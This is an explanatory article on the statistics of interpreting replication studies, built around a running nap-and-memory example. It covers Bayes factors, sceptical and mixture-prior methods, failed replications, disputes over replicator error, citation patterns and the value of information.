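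The replication provides less evidence than the original, despite having four times as many people, because its z is lower. In such a precise study, a z of 2 also means a small effect, which is not especially likely under a claim that allows for large effects. If the claim were that naps improve recall by exactly 0.2, each study would have a Bayes factor of 7.4, whichever came first. The replication would have the higher Bayes factor if the claim specified a smaller positive effect, and the original would if it specified a larger one.

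The assumed spread of effects therefore matters:

| Standard deviation of plausible effects | Original alone | Replication alone | Replication after original | Original after replication | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 5.9 |

In the first row, the replication adds more than the original did (4.1 against 3.4), but only because it came second. The original would add more if both started from the same position.

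Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, use two experiments on whether great apes understand false beliefs. In one experiment, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the place where an actor wrongly thought an object was. This result has a Bayes factor of 1.15, which is almost no evidence. In the second experiment, 17 of 22 did so, which multiplied the odds by 16.4 and brought the combined Bayes factor to 19. Alone, the second experiment would have had a Bayes factor of 6.9. The calculation treats the results as independent, but 29 of the 30 apes tested in the second experiment had also taken part in the first.

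### When the order makes a difference

With these standard errors, the replication's Bayes factor is higher after the original study than alone only if its estimate is between about 0.14 and 0.90. If the replication had found no effect, its Bayes factor would have been 0.20 alone and 0.06 after the original, because the original had led us to expect a clear benefit.

The total stays the same only if the reader carries the updated distribution from the first study into the second. Returning to the starting distribution before each study and multiplying the two Bayes factors gives 7.4 instead of 10.6. A reader who chose the starting distribution because the original found a large effect has counted the original twice.

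The studies must also measure the same effect, because a single total can't describe both if the true effect differs between them. Ly and colleagues describe a reaction-time experiment and a replication that find the same difference between conditions, although everyone in the replication is 150 milliseconds slower. Pooling the raw times adds so much variation that the replication may appear to have failed. Combining the two estimated differences, as in the nap calculation, avoids this problem.

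### The replication Bayes factor

In 2014 Josine Verhagen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers proposed a Bayes factor for replications. It compares the view of a sceptic, who thinks there is no effect, with that of a proponent, who expects an effect like the one in the original study. The original study's estimate and its uncertainty become the proponent's prior, and only the replication's data count as evidence.

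Ly and colleagues showed that there is an easier way to calculate it:

replication Bayes factor = Bayes factor of both studies / Bayes factor of the original

For the nap pair this is the 1.9 we have already found. Verhagen and Wagenmakers's proponent started with no opinion about the effect's size, and so expects 0.5 rather than 0.43. A result of 0.2 is then more of a disappointment, and the replication Bayes factor is only 1.3. (That it matches the replication's Bayes factor alone is a coincidence.)

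The division also works when the replication goes against the original. In one study, golfers told that their ball was lucky made 65% of their putts, compared with 48% for the others. The difference was significant, but Ly and colleagues found a Bayes factor of only 1.8. In a larger replication the difference was 2 percentage points, and the Bayes factor for the two studies combined was 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by 1.8 gives about 0.17, so the replication favoured no effect by almost 6 to 1. It provided about three times as much evidence against the effect as the original did for it.

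The original study doesn't limit how large this Bayes factor can get, because a replication that kept finding 0.2 could make it as large as we liked with a large enough sample. But Harms (2016) points out in *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* that the method assumes the original's estimate is valid. If that estimate is inflated, the proponent expects too large an effect, and a replication that finds a real but smaller one gets too little credit. In the table row with a standard deviation of 0.2, where the original's estimate shrinks to 0.25, the same replication multiplies the odds by 4.1.

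The method can also go wrong when the effect reverses. If only 5 of 50 apes had looked at the right place in a replication of the first ape experiment, the replication Bayes factor would have favoured the proponent by 36 to 1. Such a result would have been unlikely under both hypotheses, but the proponent's prior gave a small probability to effects in the opposite direction. If we require the effect to go in the original direction, the Bayes factor favours no effect by 72 to 1. This restriction barely changes the Bayes factor for the nap pair.

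### Satisfying a sceptic

In *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, Held (2019) objects to treating the original study and the replication alike. A replicator is challenging the original, so taking its estimate at face value assumes what is in question. Held proposes a two-step alternative.

We first find the person who is just sceptical enough to be unmoved by the original. This sceptic expects effects to be close to zero, with a prior variance of

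SE² / (z² / 1.96² − 1)

That gives a standard deviation of 0.25 for the original nap study. Someone who was 95% sure beforehand that the effect was between −0.5 and 0.5 still couldn't quite rule out zero after combining that belief with the data.

We then check whether the replication would surprise the sceptic, who expects an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.1²), or 0.27. The replication's estimate of 0.2 is within one standard deviation of 0 (p = 0.46), so it does not show that the sceptic was wrong.

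Those steps use the 5% level in both places. The sceptical p-value is the smallest level at which the replication would succeed, and for the nap pair it is 0.20. A later, more lenient version gives a one-sided p-value of 0.051, which is above the required 0.025. The replication therefore fails by either standard, even though both studies are significant.

The sceptical p-value is always larger than the p-value of either study. Even a replication of unlimited size that found 0.2 could not bring it below 0.15 here. For one that found 0.5, the limit would be 0.049. The sceptical p-value also depends on the order of the studies, and would be 0.07 if the study that found 0.2 had come first.

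Pawel and Held (2021), in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success*, apply the same idea with Bayes factors. Their sceptic has a prior that makes the original's evidence too weak to be convincing. The replication must then support an advocate of the original over the sceptic by at least as much as the original supported the sceptic's prior over no effect. The sceptical Bayes factor is the strongest level at which this holds, and for the nap pair it is only 1.1 to 1. It cannot exceed the original's evidence against no effect under the most favourable prior of this kind, which here is 5.5 to 1.

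A larger replication would not raise this ceiling. *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (Consonni and Egidi, 2024) proves that even unlimited data cannot overwhelmingly favour either the sceptic or the advocate, because both allow for the true effect and differ only in how plausible they thought it was. If the original's Bayes factor is 3 for a given sceptic and the true effect is 0.2, a replication with unlimited data would prove that naps work but favour that sceptic over the advocate by only 1.8 to 1.

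Held is right that a replication challenges the original, and these methods are a reasonable way to decide whether the original has met that challenge. Unlike significance and pooling, they penalise a replication that finds a much smaller effect. But they do not measure how likely it is that naps help, so a reader who treated 0.20 as the strength of the evidence for naps would discard much of what the replication found.

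### Learning how far to trust the original

A mixture prior lets the replication influence how much we use the original. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture priors for replication studies*, give a weight w to the original's estimate and 1 − w to a vague prior that ignores it. After the replication, the new odds on the original's component are

w / (1 − w) × (probability of the replication's result given the original) / (probability given the vague prior)

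Suppose we start at 50% and use the same vague prior as before, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The replication's result is almost equally probable under both components, so the weight stays at 50%. The best estimate of the effect is then 0.23, halfway between the pooled 0.26 and the 0.19 we would get by ignoring the original. With a much vaguer prior, containing only as much information as one person per group, the weight rises to 72%. The original looks more trustworthy in that case only because the alternative is worse at predicting anything.

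When two results conflict, the weight a reader gives the original can fall sharply. The paper's main example is a study of whether people are more willing to express prejudice when they have just shown that they are not prejudiced. The original found an effect of 0.21 (on a scale close to a correlation), and a replication at one university found −0.18. A reader would have had to give the original a starting weight of at least 99.6% to conclude from both results that there is an effect.

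We learn little from one replication about how much weight to give the original study. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues show that if a reader starts with every weight equally plausible, for an average of 50%, one replication can never move that average above 67% or below 33%. *Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar limit using a different method. In one of its examples, the original and the replication both found an effect of 0.21, but the data were still compatible with counting anything from 12% to 100% of the original's information. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust an original mostly from what they know about how it was done and published.

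| Method | Question | Result for the nap pair | How the original limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication's significance | Would this result be unusual if naps did nothing? | p = 0.046 | Only by setting the direction |
| Pooling | What is the best estimate if both studies are sound? | 0.26, z = 2.9 | A strong original can almost guarantee success |
| Replication Bayes factor | Does the replication fit the original's effect better than no effect? | 1.3 to 1.9 | No ceiling, but an inflated original lowers it |
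| Sceptical p-value | Would the replication surprise someone the original just failed to convince? | 0.20 | Never below the original's 0.012 |
| Sceptical Bayes factor | Does the replication favour an advocate of the original over such a sceptic? | 1.1 | Never above 5.5 |
| Mixture prior | How far should the original influence the estimate? | Weight stays at 50% | The starting weight matters most |

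### How much discount it takes

So far we have counted the original in full, and it has been the stronger study. A reader may want to discount it because of selection or possible flaws. Pawel and colleagues do this with a power prior, which counts only a share α of the original's information. This is the same as dividing the original's squared standard error by α. If α is 0.5, we treat the original as if it had found the same effect with 25 people per group instead of 50.

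| Share of the original counted (α) | Original | Replication multiplies this by | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.63 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.41 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The replication adds more than the original once we count less than about 63% of the original. That threshold is partly due to the replication's advantage from coming second. If we compare the two studies alone, the threshold is about 41%. The replication's own contribution hardly changes down the table, so it overtakes the original almost entirely because the original's contribution shrinks.

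The replication's result is most probable if α is exactly 0.5. At that value, the replication would add more evidence than the original if we count the studies in chronological order, but not if we compare each study alone. However, the result is only 1.1 times as probable at 0.5 as at 1, so this is a very weak reason to discount anything.

A power prior makes the original study less precise but leaves its estimate at 0.5. Selection also inflates the estimate, and correcting for that can reduce the evidence much further. Suppose teams kept testing naps until one got a significant result, and only that result was published. Andrews and Kasy's correction for repeated attempts at one claim would reduce the original's Bayes factor from 5.5 to about 0.8. The replication then multiplies the odds by about 3.3, which gives a combined Bayes factor of 2.7, and all the evidence for the claim comes from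 the replication.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) uses a simpler correction. If naps do nothing and only results below 0.05 get published, a published p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so dividing it by 0.05 turns it back into an ordinary p-value. The original study's 0.012 becomes 0.25, which is much weaker evidence than the replication's 0.046.

Corrected originals often still provide evidence. When the paper applied the same correction to the Reproducibility Project, 39 of the originals were still significant, compared with 34 of the replications. Combining each corrected original with its replication gave 47 significant results. Some of the 39 may be wrong, because dividing by 0.05 doesn't correct for flaws in a study, which can produce very small p-values. Still, ignoring every original would have meant losing a good deal of evidence.

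### An order of work

With two published results, a reader can proceed as follows.

1. Write down each estimate and its standard error. If a paper gives only a 95% confidence interval, divide its width by 3.92.
2. Divide the difference between the estimates by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the answer is well above 2, look for a flaw or a real difference between the studies before combining them.
3. Choose a range of plausible effects and a discount for the original, using what is known about the field and about how the original was done, and not the two results themselves.
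4. Calculate the Bayes factor of the discounted original and of both studies together. Divide the second by the first to find what the replication added. If the studies share a possible source of error, reduce this figure as well.
5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable ranges and discounts.
6. Multiply the prior odds of the claim by the Bayes factor for both studies.

If the nap claim starts with a probability of 10%, it ends at 54% when the original study counts in full, 28% when half of it counts, and 19% when a quarter does. A reader who can't choose among these weights should report the range from 19% to 54%.

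## When the replication fails

A failed replication makes a claim less likely, but it is usually weaker evidence than a success would have been. With the benchmark's 80% power and 5% false-positive rate, a positive result is 16 times as probable if naps help as if they don't, while a negative result is only about 5 times as probable if they don't help as if they do. Chance explains a failure more easily than a success because the study misses a real effect one time in five but finds a nonexistent one only one time in twenty.

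Higher power changes the balance.

| Power | Success favours the claim by | Failure counts against it by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 80% | 16 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 99% | 19.8 to 1 | 95 to 1 |

A successful replication and a failed one are equally strong evidence at 95% power, because the study is then as likely to miss a real effect as to report a false one. As power rises further, the strength of a success stays below 20 to 1, but the strength of a failure has no upper limit. If a positive original study has raised the probability of the nap claim to 64%, a failed replication lowers it to 27% at 80% power and to under 2% at 99% power.

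SCORE belongs in the bottom row if the true effects are as large as the originals reported, since its median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect of that size. But the median correlation in the replications was only two-fifths as large. A study has 99.6% power when the true effect is about 4.6 standard errors from zero. Two-fifths of that is about 1.8 standard errors, less than the 1.96 needed for significance, so the power falls to about 45%. A failed replication then counts against an effect of the reported size by about 240 to 1, but against an effect two-fifths as large by only 1.8 to 1.

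### How often a significant result repeats

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, August 2026) estimates how often a result with a given p-value would be significant again, in the same direction, in a replication of the same size. If the true effect were exactly as large as a just-significant estimate, the chance would be 50%, because half of new estimates would fall short of the threshold. The true effect is usually smaller than the estimate because of the winner's curse, so the chance is usually below 50%.

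In their model, each study has a true effect z, measured in units of its own standard error. The study's estimate is z plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A journal then publishes the result with a probability that depends only on how significant it is. If the original's p-value corresponds to an estimate of c standard errors, the chance that a replication succeeds is

r(p) = ∫ Φ(z − 1.96) φ(c − z) π(z) dz / ∫ φ(c − z) π(z) dz

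Here Φ(z − 1.96) is the replication's power if the true effect is z, φ(c − z) measures how well that effect predicts the original estimate, and π(z) is how common such effects are in the field, with both directions treated alike. The formula averages the replication's power over all possible true effects, giving more weight to those that fit the original result. Publication bias doesn't affect this average, because journals treat all results with the same p-value alike.

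Vu and Faridani applied the model to the original studies from three replication projects, covering 18 economics experiments, 73 psychology findings and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They took the distribution of true effects from Vu's earlier estimates, which used only original studies and corrected for publication bias. Vu assumed that true effects and standard errors are unrelated and that each follows a gamma distribution.

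They then compared the model's forecasts with the replication results, allowing for the replications' actual sample sizes. For 70 findings, they could also compare the forecasts with prediction markets. The model's forecasts closely matched the observed success rates on average, while the markets were somewhat too optimistic. The average squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.216 for the model and 0.220 for the markets, and the markets did better on the social science experiments. Giving every finding a 50% chance would score 0.25, so neither method was very good at predicting which findings would replicate. The test therefore supports the model's average rates more than its forecasts for individual findings.

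| | Economics experiments | Psychology | Social science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if p = 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Chance of success if p = 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Chance of success if p = 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |
| p-value needed for an 80% chance | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Originals with a p-value that low | 3 of 18 | 7 of 68 | 7 of 21 |

So if an original result only just reached significance, we should expect a replication of the same size to fail, even if nobody made a mistake. Vu and Faridani attribute this to low power in the original studies and doubt that publication bias or p-hacking explains much of it. The model assumes that each study tests a separate claim, in which case selection cancels out. If several teams had tested the same claim and hidden their failures, the chance of a successful replication would be even lower. P-hacking that nudges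 a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 would hardly matter, because the chance of success is almost the same at both values, but picking the best of five tests could matter a lot more.

They also analysed 21,740 test results from 684 economics articles, using a method that makes fewer assumptions. A result with p = 0.05 had a 34% chance of repeating if it came from a randomised trial and a 43% to 50% chance if it came from an observational study, which typically had a larger sample. These figures are for a hypothetical replication that applies the same analysis to a new sample from the same population. It would repeat any bias in the method, so the higher figure doesn't mean the observational results are more likely to be true.

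### What one more result does to a just-significant finding

Vu and Faridani also calculate how a replication changes the probability that the true effect is close to zero. They count an effect as near zero if a replication of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. This means an effect smaller than about a third of the study's standard error, or 0.06 standard deviations for a nap study with fifty people per group. With r for the overall chance of success and r₀ for the chance if the effect is near zero,

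probability of a near-zero effect after a success = probability before × r₀ / r

probability of a near-zero effect after a failure = probability before × (1 − r₀) / (1 − r)

For an original result with p = 0.05, this gives:

| | Before the replication | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics experiments | 16% | 2% | 21% |
| Social science experiments | 76% | 21% | 82% |

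In either field, a failed replication only slightly raises the probability that the effect is near zero. In economics, a replication of a near-zero effect would fail at least 95% of the time, but replications of just-significant findings fail 75% of the time overall.

Replications provide similar amounts of evidence in economics and in the social science experiments. A success divides the odds of a near-zero effect by about 9 in economics and 12 in the social science experiments, and a failure multiplies them by about 1.4 in both. The fields look very different because their starting probabilities differ. The effect behind a just-significant finding in *Nature* or *Science* was probably near zero before the replication, so one success still leaves considerable doubt.

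These figures apply to replications of the same size as the original. Vu and Faridani recommend that replicators use the largest sample they can, because a larger sample makes both success and failure more informative.

### Evidence of no effect or no evidence

A result that is not significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, we have to ask which effects the result makes unlikely. If a replication's estimate is x, the Bayes factor for no effect against a true effect of d is

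exp[d(d − 2x) / (2 × SE²)]

Suppose three replications of the nap study each find an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations. None is significant, but they do not provide the same evidence.

| People per group | 90% interval | Odds against an effect of 0.5 | Odds against 0.2 | Odds against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.28 to 0.38 | 12 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | Even |
| 200 | −0.11 to 0.21 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | Even |
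| 1,000 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Overwhelming | 148 to 1 | Even |

The smallest replication is good evidence that naps don't help by 0.5 standard deviations, but it provides almost no evidence about an effect of 0.2. The largest nearly rules out 0.2. None of them can distinguish no effect from an effect of 0.1, because the estimate is halfway between the two. More data would eventually settle that question, but some smaller effect would always remain possible.

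A reader therefore has to decide which effects are too small to matter. In an equivalence test, researchers set a range of negligible effects, such as −0.2 to 0.2, and treat the effect as practically absent if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside it. Only the study with 1,000 people per group passes. Researchers should set the range before they see the data, because almost any result will pass if the range is wide enough.

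Bayes factors require a similar choice, because they depend on which effect sizes are considered plausible. If the plausible effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the middle replication favours no effect by 4.5 to 1. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the ratio is only 2 to 1, so the same failure counts more against a theory that predicted large effects.

Two null results can also agree without adding much evidence. Alongi and colleagues describe a cancer biology project in which 80% of 15 null effects replicated, compared with 40% of 97 positive effects. This doesn't make null results more trustworthy, because a replication too small to detect an effect will usually produce a null result too.

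### Did the replicators make a mistake?

A large sample doesn't help if the replicators got the procedure wrong. Mitchell (2014), in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications*, argued that because of this possibility, failed replications have no scientific value. When experiments fail, scientists first suspect their own mistakes, and Mitchell, a Harvard psychologist, admitted to several. In one case, a volunteer had already taken part in a pilot study and knew the hypothesis. In another, an analysis used a dozen copies of the same brain scan instead of a different scan for each person.

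Mitchell also pointed out that published methods leave out much of what a skilled experimenter knows. People in a brain scanner must lie almost perfectly still, so Mitchell's laboratory pleads with them not to sneeze or wiggle their feet, but its papers never mention this. A replicator who follows the published method can miss a necessary step, like a cook whose recipe doesn't say to peel the onion.

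A failed replication can be evidence against a claim even if mistakes are the most common reason for failure, as they may well be. Suppose all 274 of the claims that SCORE tested were true, and replicators' mistakes caused every failure. Then 45% of replications of true claims would fail. If a claim were false, about 97.5% of replications would fail to find a significant effect in the original direction. So even on the assumption most favourable to Mitchell, a failure is more than twice as probable if the claim is false than if it is true.

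Replicators can also check their competence by testing for a known effect, such as whether people remember more words after studying a list twice. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they botched the nap study too badly to detect anything, and that a sound study would have 95% power. A failure then counts against the nap effect by 2.3 to 1. If sound studies pass the extra check 90% of the time and botched ones pass it 10% of the time, passing lowers the risk of a botched study to 7%, and the same failure then counts against the effect by 8.5 to 1.

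A failed replication is evidence even when the replicators are inexperienced, though their skill affects how much it should change our estimate of the effect. The blog post *Jason Mitchell's essay* (2014) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a rigorous laboratory finds an effect of 0.5 using a device that needs careful handling, and an inexperienced laboratory rushes a replication and finds nothing. In the second, the original is a small study in a field known for p-hacking, and a much larger replication finds nothing. The post's best guess at the true effect is about 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

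Mitchell's second argument relied on a supposed asymmetry between positive and negative results. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans are observed. Mitchell concluded that anyone who doubts a positive finding should explain how it came about, for instance by identifying an error in the method.

This is wrong because a significant result is less reliable than a clear view of a swan. When there is no effect, even a sound study reports one 5% of the time, and selective publication makes such reports more common in journals. Most psychological claims are also about averages, so one person remembering more after a nap does not show that naps help people in general.

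To show that replicators make mistakes, Mitchell cites two attempts to repeat a finding that Asian women do better on a mathematics test after a reminder of their Asian identity. One succeeded and the other failed. Chance could explain this even if neither team made a mistake. If both studies had 80% power, a real effect would produce one success and one failure 32% of the time, compared with 9.5% if there were no effect, so the mixed result would favour a real effect by 3.4 to 1. If both had 99% power, the same result would count against the effect by almost 5 to 1.

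Mitchell's historical example is stronger. Early studies of implicit prejudice, people's unconscious bias towards social groups, gave erratic results, and some researchers could not repeat their own findings. Better methods later made the effects easy to reproduce. So a run of failures can mislead when a field's measurements are poor. But we remember this case because the effect survived, and we can't infer from it how many other erratic effects disappeared for good.

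Esarey (2014), in *What does a failed replication really mean?*, partly agrees with Mitchell and recommends being equally sceptical of the original and the replication. A single failed replication can easily be wrong. Repeated failures were decisive for cold fusion, where several teams tried hard to reproduce a reported nuclear reaction and none could. Esarey simulated replications of effects that were all real, with replicators whose choices pushed their estimates half a standard error towards zero. About 30% of the replications failed. I calculate from the same settings that about 16% would have failed without that push.

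### Changed conditions and flexible analyses

Competent replicators may get a different result because they studied different people or changed the procedure. In 2016, Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues raised this problem with the Reproducibility Project. According to the Harvard Gazette, they argued that many of its replications differed greatly from the original studies, so the project had underestimated how many failures to expect by chance. After correcting for this, they found no more failures than chance could explain.

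Changed conditions make replications harder to interpret. But chance being able to explain the failures does not show that it did, just as a small study's failure to find an effect does not show that there is none. If the differences between studies were random, they should have made some effects larger and others smaller, but the replications' effects were on average about half the size of the originals. Changed conditions could explain this only if they mostly weakened the effects, perhaps because the original teams had found the conditions that produced the strongest effects.

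*Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) examines one dispute. Bryan and others had reported that more people voted after answering survey questions about "being a voter" than after answering questions about "voting". They explained that the noun presents voting as a chance to be a certain kind of person. The two original experiments took place just before elections, one for US president and the other for governor of New Jersey.

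The first replication, by Gerber and colleagues, had more than 14 times as many participants as the original study and found no effect. It took place before primary elections in which nearly half the contests had only one candidate. Bryan and colleagues argued that few people would value being a voter in such an election, and that the theory therefore did not predict an effect. Gerber's team then ran a second replication before more prominent elections and again reported no effect.

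Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the second data set. Gerber's models had included 120 control variables, many so closely related that the software had to drop 25 of them. In a simple comparison among people surveyed the day before the election, the noun raised turnout by 5.8 percentage points (one-sided p = 0.036). To avoid relying on a single analysis, Bryan's team then ran 270 versions they considered reasonable. About half were significant, and the median effect was 3.6 points. When they shuffled the data to remove any real effect, only 3.1% of the shuffled sets gave as many significant results.

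They also ran a wider set of 1,200 analyses that included choices Gerber's team had made, and the median effect was 2.9 points. This is good evidence that the second replication was not a clear failure, but weaker evidence that the wording works. The p-values for the full sets of analyses range from 0.015 to 0.034, which by the 1/(−e p ln p) limit correspond to Bayes factors of at most about 3 to 6. Bryan was defending an earlier finding and helped decide which analyses were reasonable. The journal has since issued a correction to the paper, another reason not to rely too much on the exact figures.

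Overturning a famous result attracts more attention than confirming it, so replicators may have a motive to choose analyses that produce a null result, which Bryan and colleagues call "null hacking". Preregistration doesn't fully prevent this, because replicators can commit in advance to an analysis that is unlikely to detect an effect.

### Testing whether context matters

Defenders of an original finding can always name some difference between the two studies. Researchers can test whether that difference matters by varying it deliberately. The Many Labs projects repeated the same experiments in many places and reported that effects varied little between online and in-person studies, or between Western and other countries. Bryan and colleagues think critics conclude too much from this, because nobody expects every difference to matter. A fair test would vary a condition that is important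 according to the theory.

Sometimes a condition is obviously important. In one study of charitable giving that Bryan and colleagues describe, 11.8% of people who received a letter donated. The replicators sent a mass email instead, and fewer than 0.002% of recipients donated. When almost nobody donates under any version of the message, researchers have little chance of detecting a difference between versions.

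Other cases are harder, and the original authors' advice doesn't always help, as the failures in Many Labs 4 suggest. The most convincing test would have both sides agree in advance on the condition that matters and then run the study with and without it. If the effect appears only where the original authors predicted, they have explained the failure but also narrowed their claim. If naps help only in silence, a school with noisy classrooms has less reason to schedule them.

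### Does it matter which study came first?

In the 2016 blog post *Replication crisis crisis*, Gelman objected that Gilbert's team treated the original study as the standard that the replication had to match. No replication is exact, so a difference between two studies is no more a fault in the second than in the first. The time-reversal heuristic is to imagine that the replication came first. A preregistered study would have found nothing, and a less controlled study on a similar topic would then have reported p < 0.05. Few people would think the second study had overturned the first.

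Gelman agreed with Gilbert's team that the Reproducibility Project had not sampled psychology as a whole, so its success rate could not represent the field. He still considered the failures informative, especially because some researchers never accepted that their published findings might be wrong.

The heuristic also keeps us from dismissing a strong original study because of a weak replication. If a large, careful study finds an effect and a small replication doesn't, we can imagine the small study coming first and ask whether it would have made us reject the large one. Mitchell would believe the positive study in either order, so the heuristic doesn't answer his argument, but positive results can also be wrong.

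Gelman expected researchers to cling to whichever study came first. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* (Ernst and colleagues, 2018), which Gelman co-wrote, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 298 academics and 365 psychology students. Everyone read about two studies of a treatment for panic attacks. One had 40 patients and found a benefit of 0.78 standard deviations (p = 0.02). The other had 200 patients and found a slight difference in the opposite direction (−0.14, p = 0.34). Some participants read the small study first, and the others started with the large one. After each study, they rated their belief in the treatment on a nine-point scale.

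People who read the positive study first ended with less belief in the treatment than those who read the negative one first, the opposite of what we would expect if people cling to the first study. The gap was about 1.1 standard deviations among academics and 0.85 among students. For academics, the positive study had about the same influence in either position, but the negative study lowered belief much more when it came second, as a failed replication. Ernst and colleagues suggest that years of news about failed replications may have made people quick to lose trust.

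This difference has no basis in the numbers. The method used earlier for the nap studies gives a pooled estimate of 0.01 whichever study came first. The two results are 2.7 standard errors apart, which is reason to suspect selection, a flaw or a real difference between the studies.

But the order may carry information about selection. If journals prefer positive results, a small positive study that appeared first is more likely to be a lucky result than one run to check an earlier failure. Lower trust when the positive study came first could therefore be partly reasonable. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues cite the experiment in support of methods that treat the original and the replication differently. How people react is a poor reason to choose such a method, and evidence of selection would be a better one.

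The experiment also has limits. One participant remarked that researchers normally spend more than 90 seconds on a result. Participants read the second study immediately after the first, but a scientist may have believed a finding for years, and perhaps built a career on it, before a replication fails. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that people might become attached to the first study over time.

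### Do scientists stop citing the original?

Citations give some idea of how researchers respond to a failed replication over the years. Von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 that other teams had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced later citations of the original by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original also cited its replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* likewise found little change in citations after 95 replications from the Reproducibility Project.

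These studies covered so few articles that they could easily have missed a modest decline in citations. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) examined 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by 14% on average. The drop grew over time, but most of the citations continued. Lab Manager describes a study in which papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap remained after the replications were published.

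Economists seem to respond even less. *Is economics self‐correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2024) reviewed replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and the comments did not reduce citations of the original papers, even when they found serious problems. Replicators and original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood.

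A small drop in citations after a failed replication can be reasonable, because one failed replication of modest size should change our minds only a little, and researchers also cite papers for their methods or to criticise them. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, avoided much of this difficulty by choosing four cases with very strong replications and reading later articles to see how they used the originals. The replications had between 23 and 211 times as many participants as the originals.

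One example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The classic study had 67 participants and found an effect of 2.05 standard deviations. The replication had 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The share of citations that favoured the original was 79% before the replication and 77% afterwards. In 2019, only 18% of the articles that cited the original also cited the replication.

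In another case, on whether facial expressions influence emotions, favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%. The share of articles that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

Across all the cases, 60 articles cited both studies and still favoured the original, and about half of them gave a reason. Hardwicke and colleagues counted 58 arguments in defence of the originals, some of them in articles that did not favour the original overall. Of these arguments, 45 were based on differences in methods or conditions, 11 on other evidence and only 2 on the replicators' lack of expertise. The objection about methods had some basis in the case of ego depletion, because the replication used a modified, computer-based task. But an author who thinks the task explains the failure can still cite the replication and say so.

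Researchers are now studying citations on a larger scale. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, presented preliminary results from a library of more than 1,000 replications in different fields. The *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer*, an online tool built on the same library, shows how citations to each original study changed. Its developers have also planned a randomised trial in which they will notify some preprint authors about replications of the studies they cite. If those authors then change their citations, some of the neglect must have come from not knowing about the replications.

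## Choose between a replication and a new study

A replication can provide strong evidence about a claim and still be a poor use of money. If nobody would act differently after learning whether naps help memory, replicating a nap study has little practical value, and the same money might have tested something more useful. A funder therefore has to consider what people will do with a result as well as how much evidence it provides.

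### What a result is worth

We can value a study by how much it improves our decisions:

value of a study = expected payoff if we decide after the result − expected payoff if we decide now

Suppose a school district is considering scheduled naps, which would bring benefits worth $100,000 if naps help and waste $100,000 of teaching time if they don't. After one positive benchmark study, the claim that naps help is 64% likely to be true. Scheduling naps has an expected payoff of $28,000 (0.64 × $100,000 − 0.36 × $100,000), so the district would go ahead.

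If the district pays for a replication first, the replication has a 47% chance of failing. A failure would lower the claim's probability to 27%, and the district would drop the plan. The expected payoff of deciding after the replication is $49,400, so the replication is worth $21,400 before we subtract its cost.

All of that value comes from the chance that the replication changes the decision. If the claim were already 95% likely, a failed replication would lower its probability only to 80%, so the district would schedule naps anyway and the replication would be worth nothing. With these payoffs, a benchmark replication has value only if the claim's probability is between about 6% and 83%, and it is worth most at 50%.

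Suppose the district could instead pay for the first test of a new memory exercise that has a 2% chance of working. The exercise would be worth $1 million if it worked, and adopting it would waste $100,000 if it didn't. A positive result would raise the chance that it works to 25%, which is enough to justify adopting it.

| Study | Probability of the claim now | Information expected | Value before costs |
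|---|---|---|---|
| Replication of the nap study | 64% | 0.43 bits | $21,400 |
| First test of an exercise worth $1 million | 2% | 0.05 bits | $11,100 |
| First test of an exercise worth $2 million | 2% | 0.05 bits | $27,100 |

The replication has about eight times the expected information of either new test, but the test of the $2 million exercise is worth more. If developing materials for that test added more than $5,700 to its cost, the replication would be the better choice.

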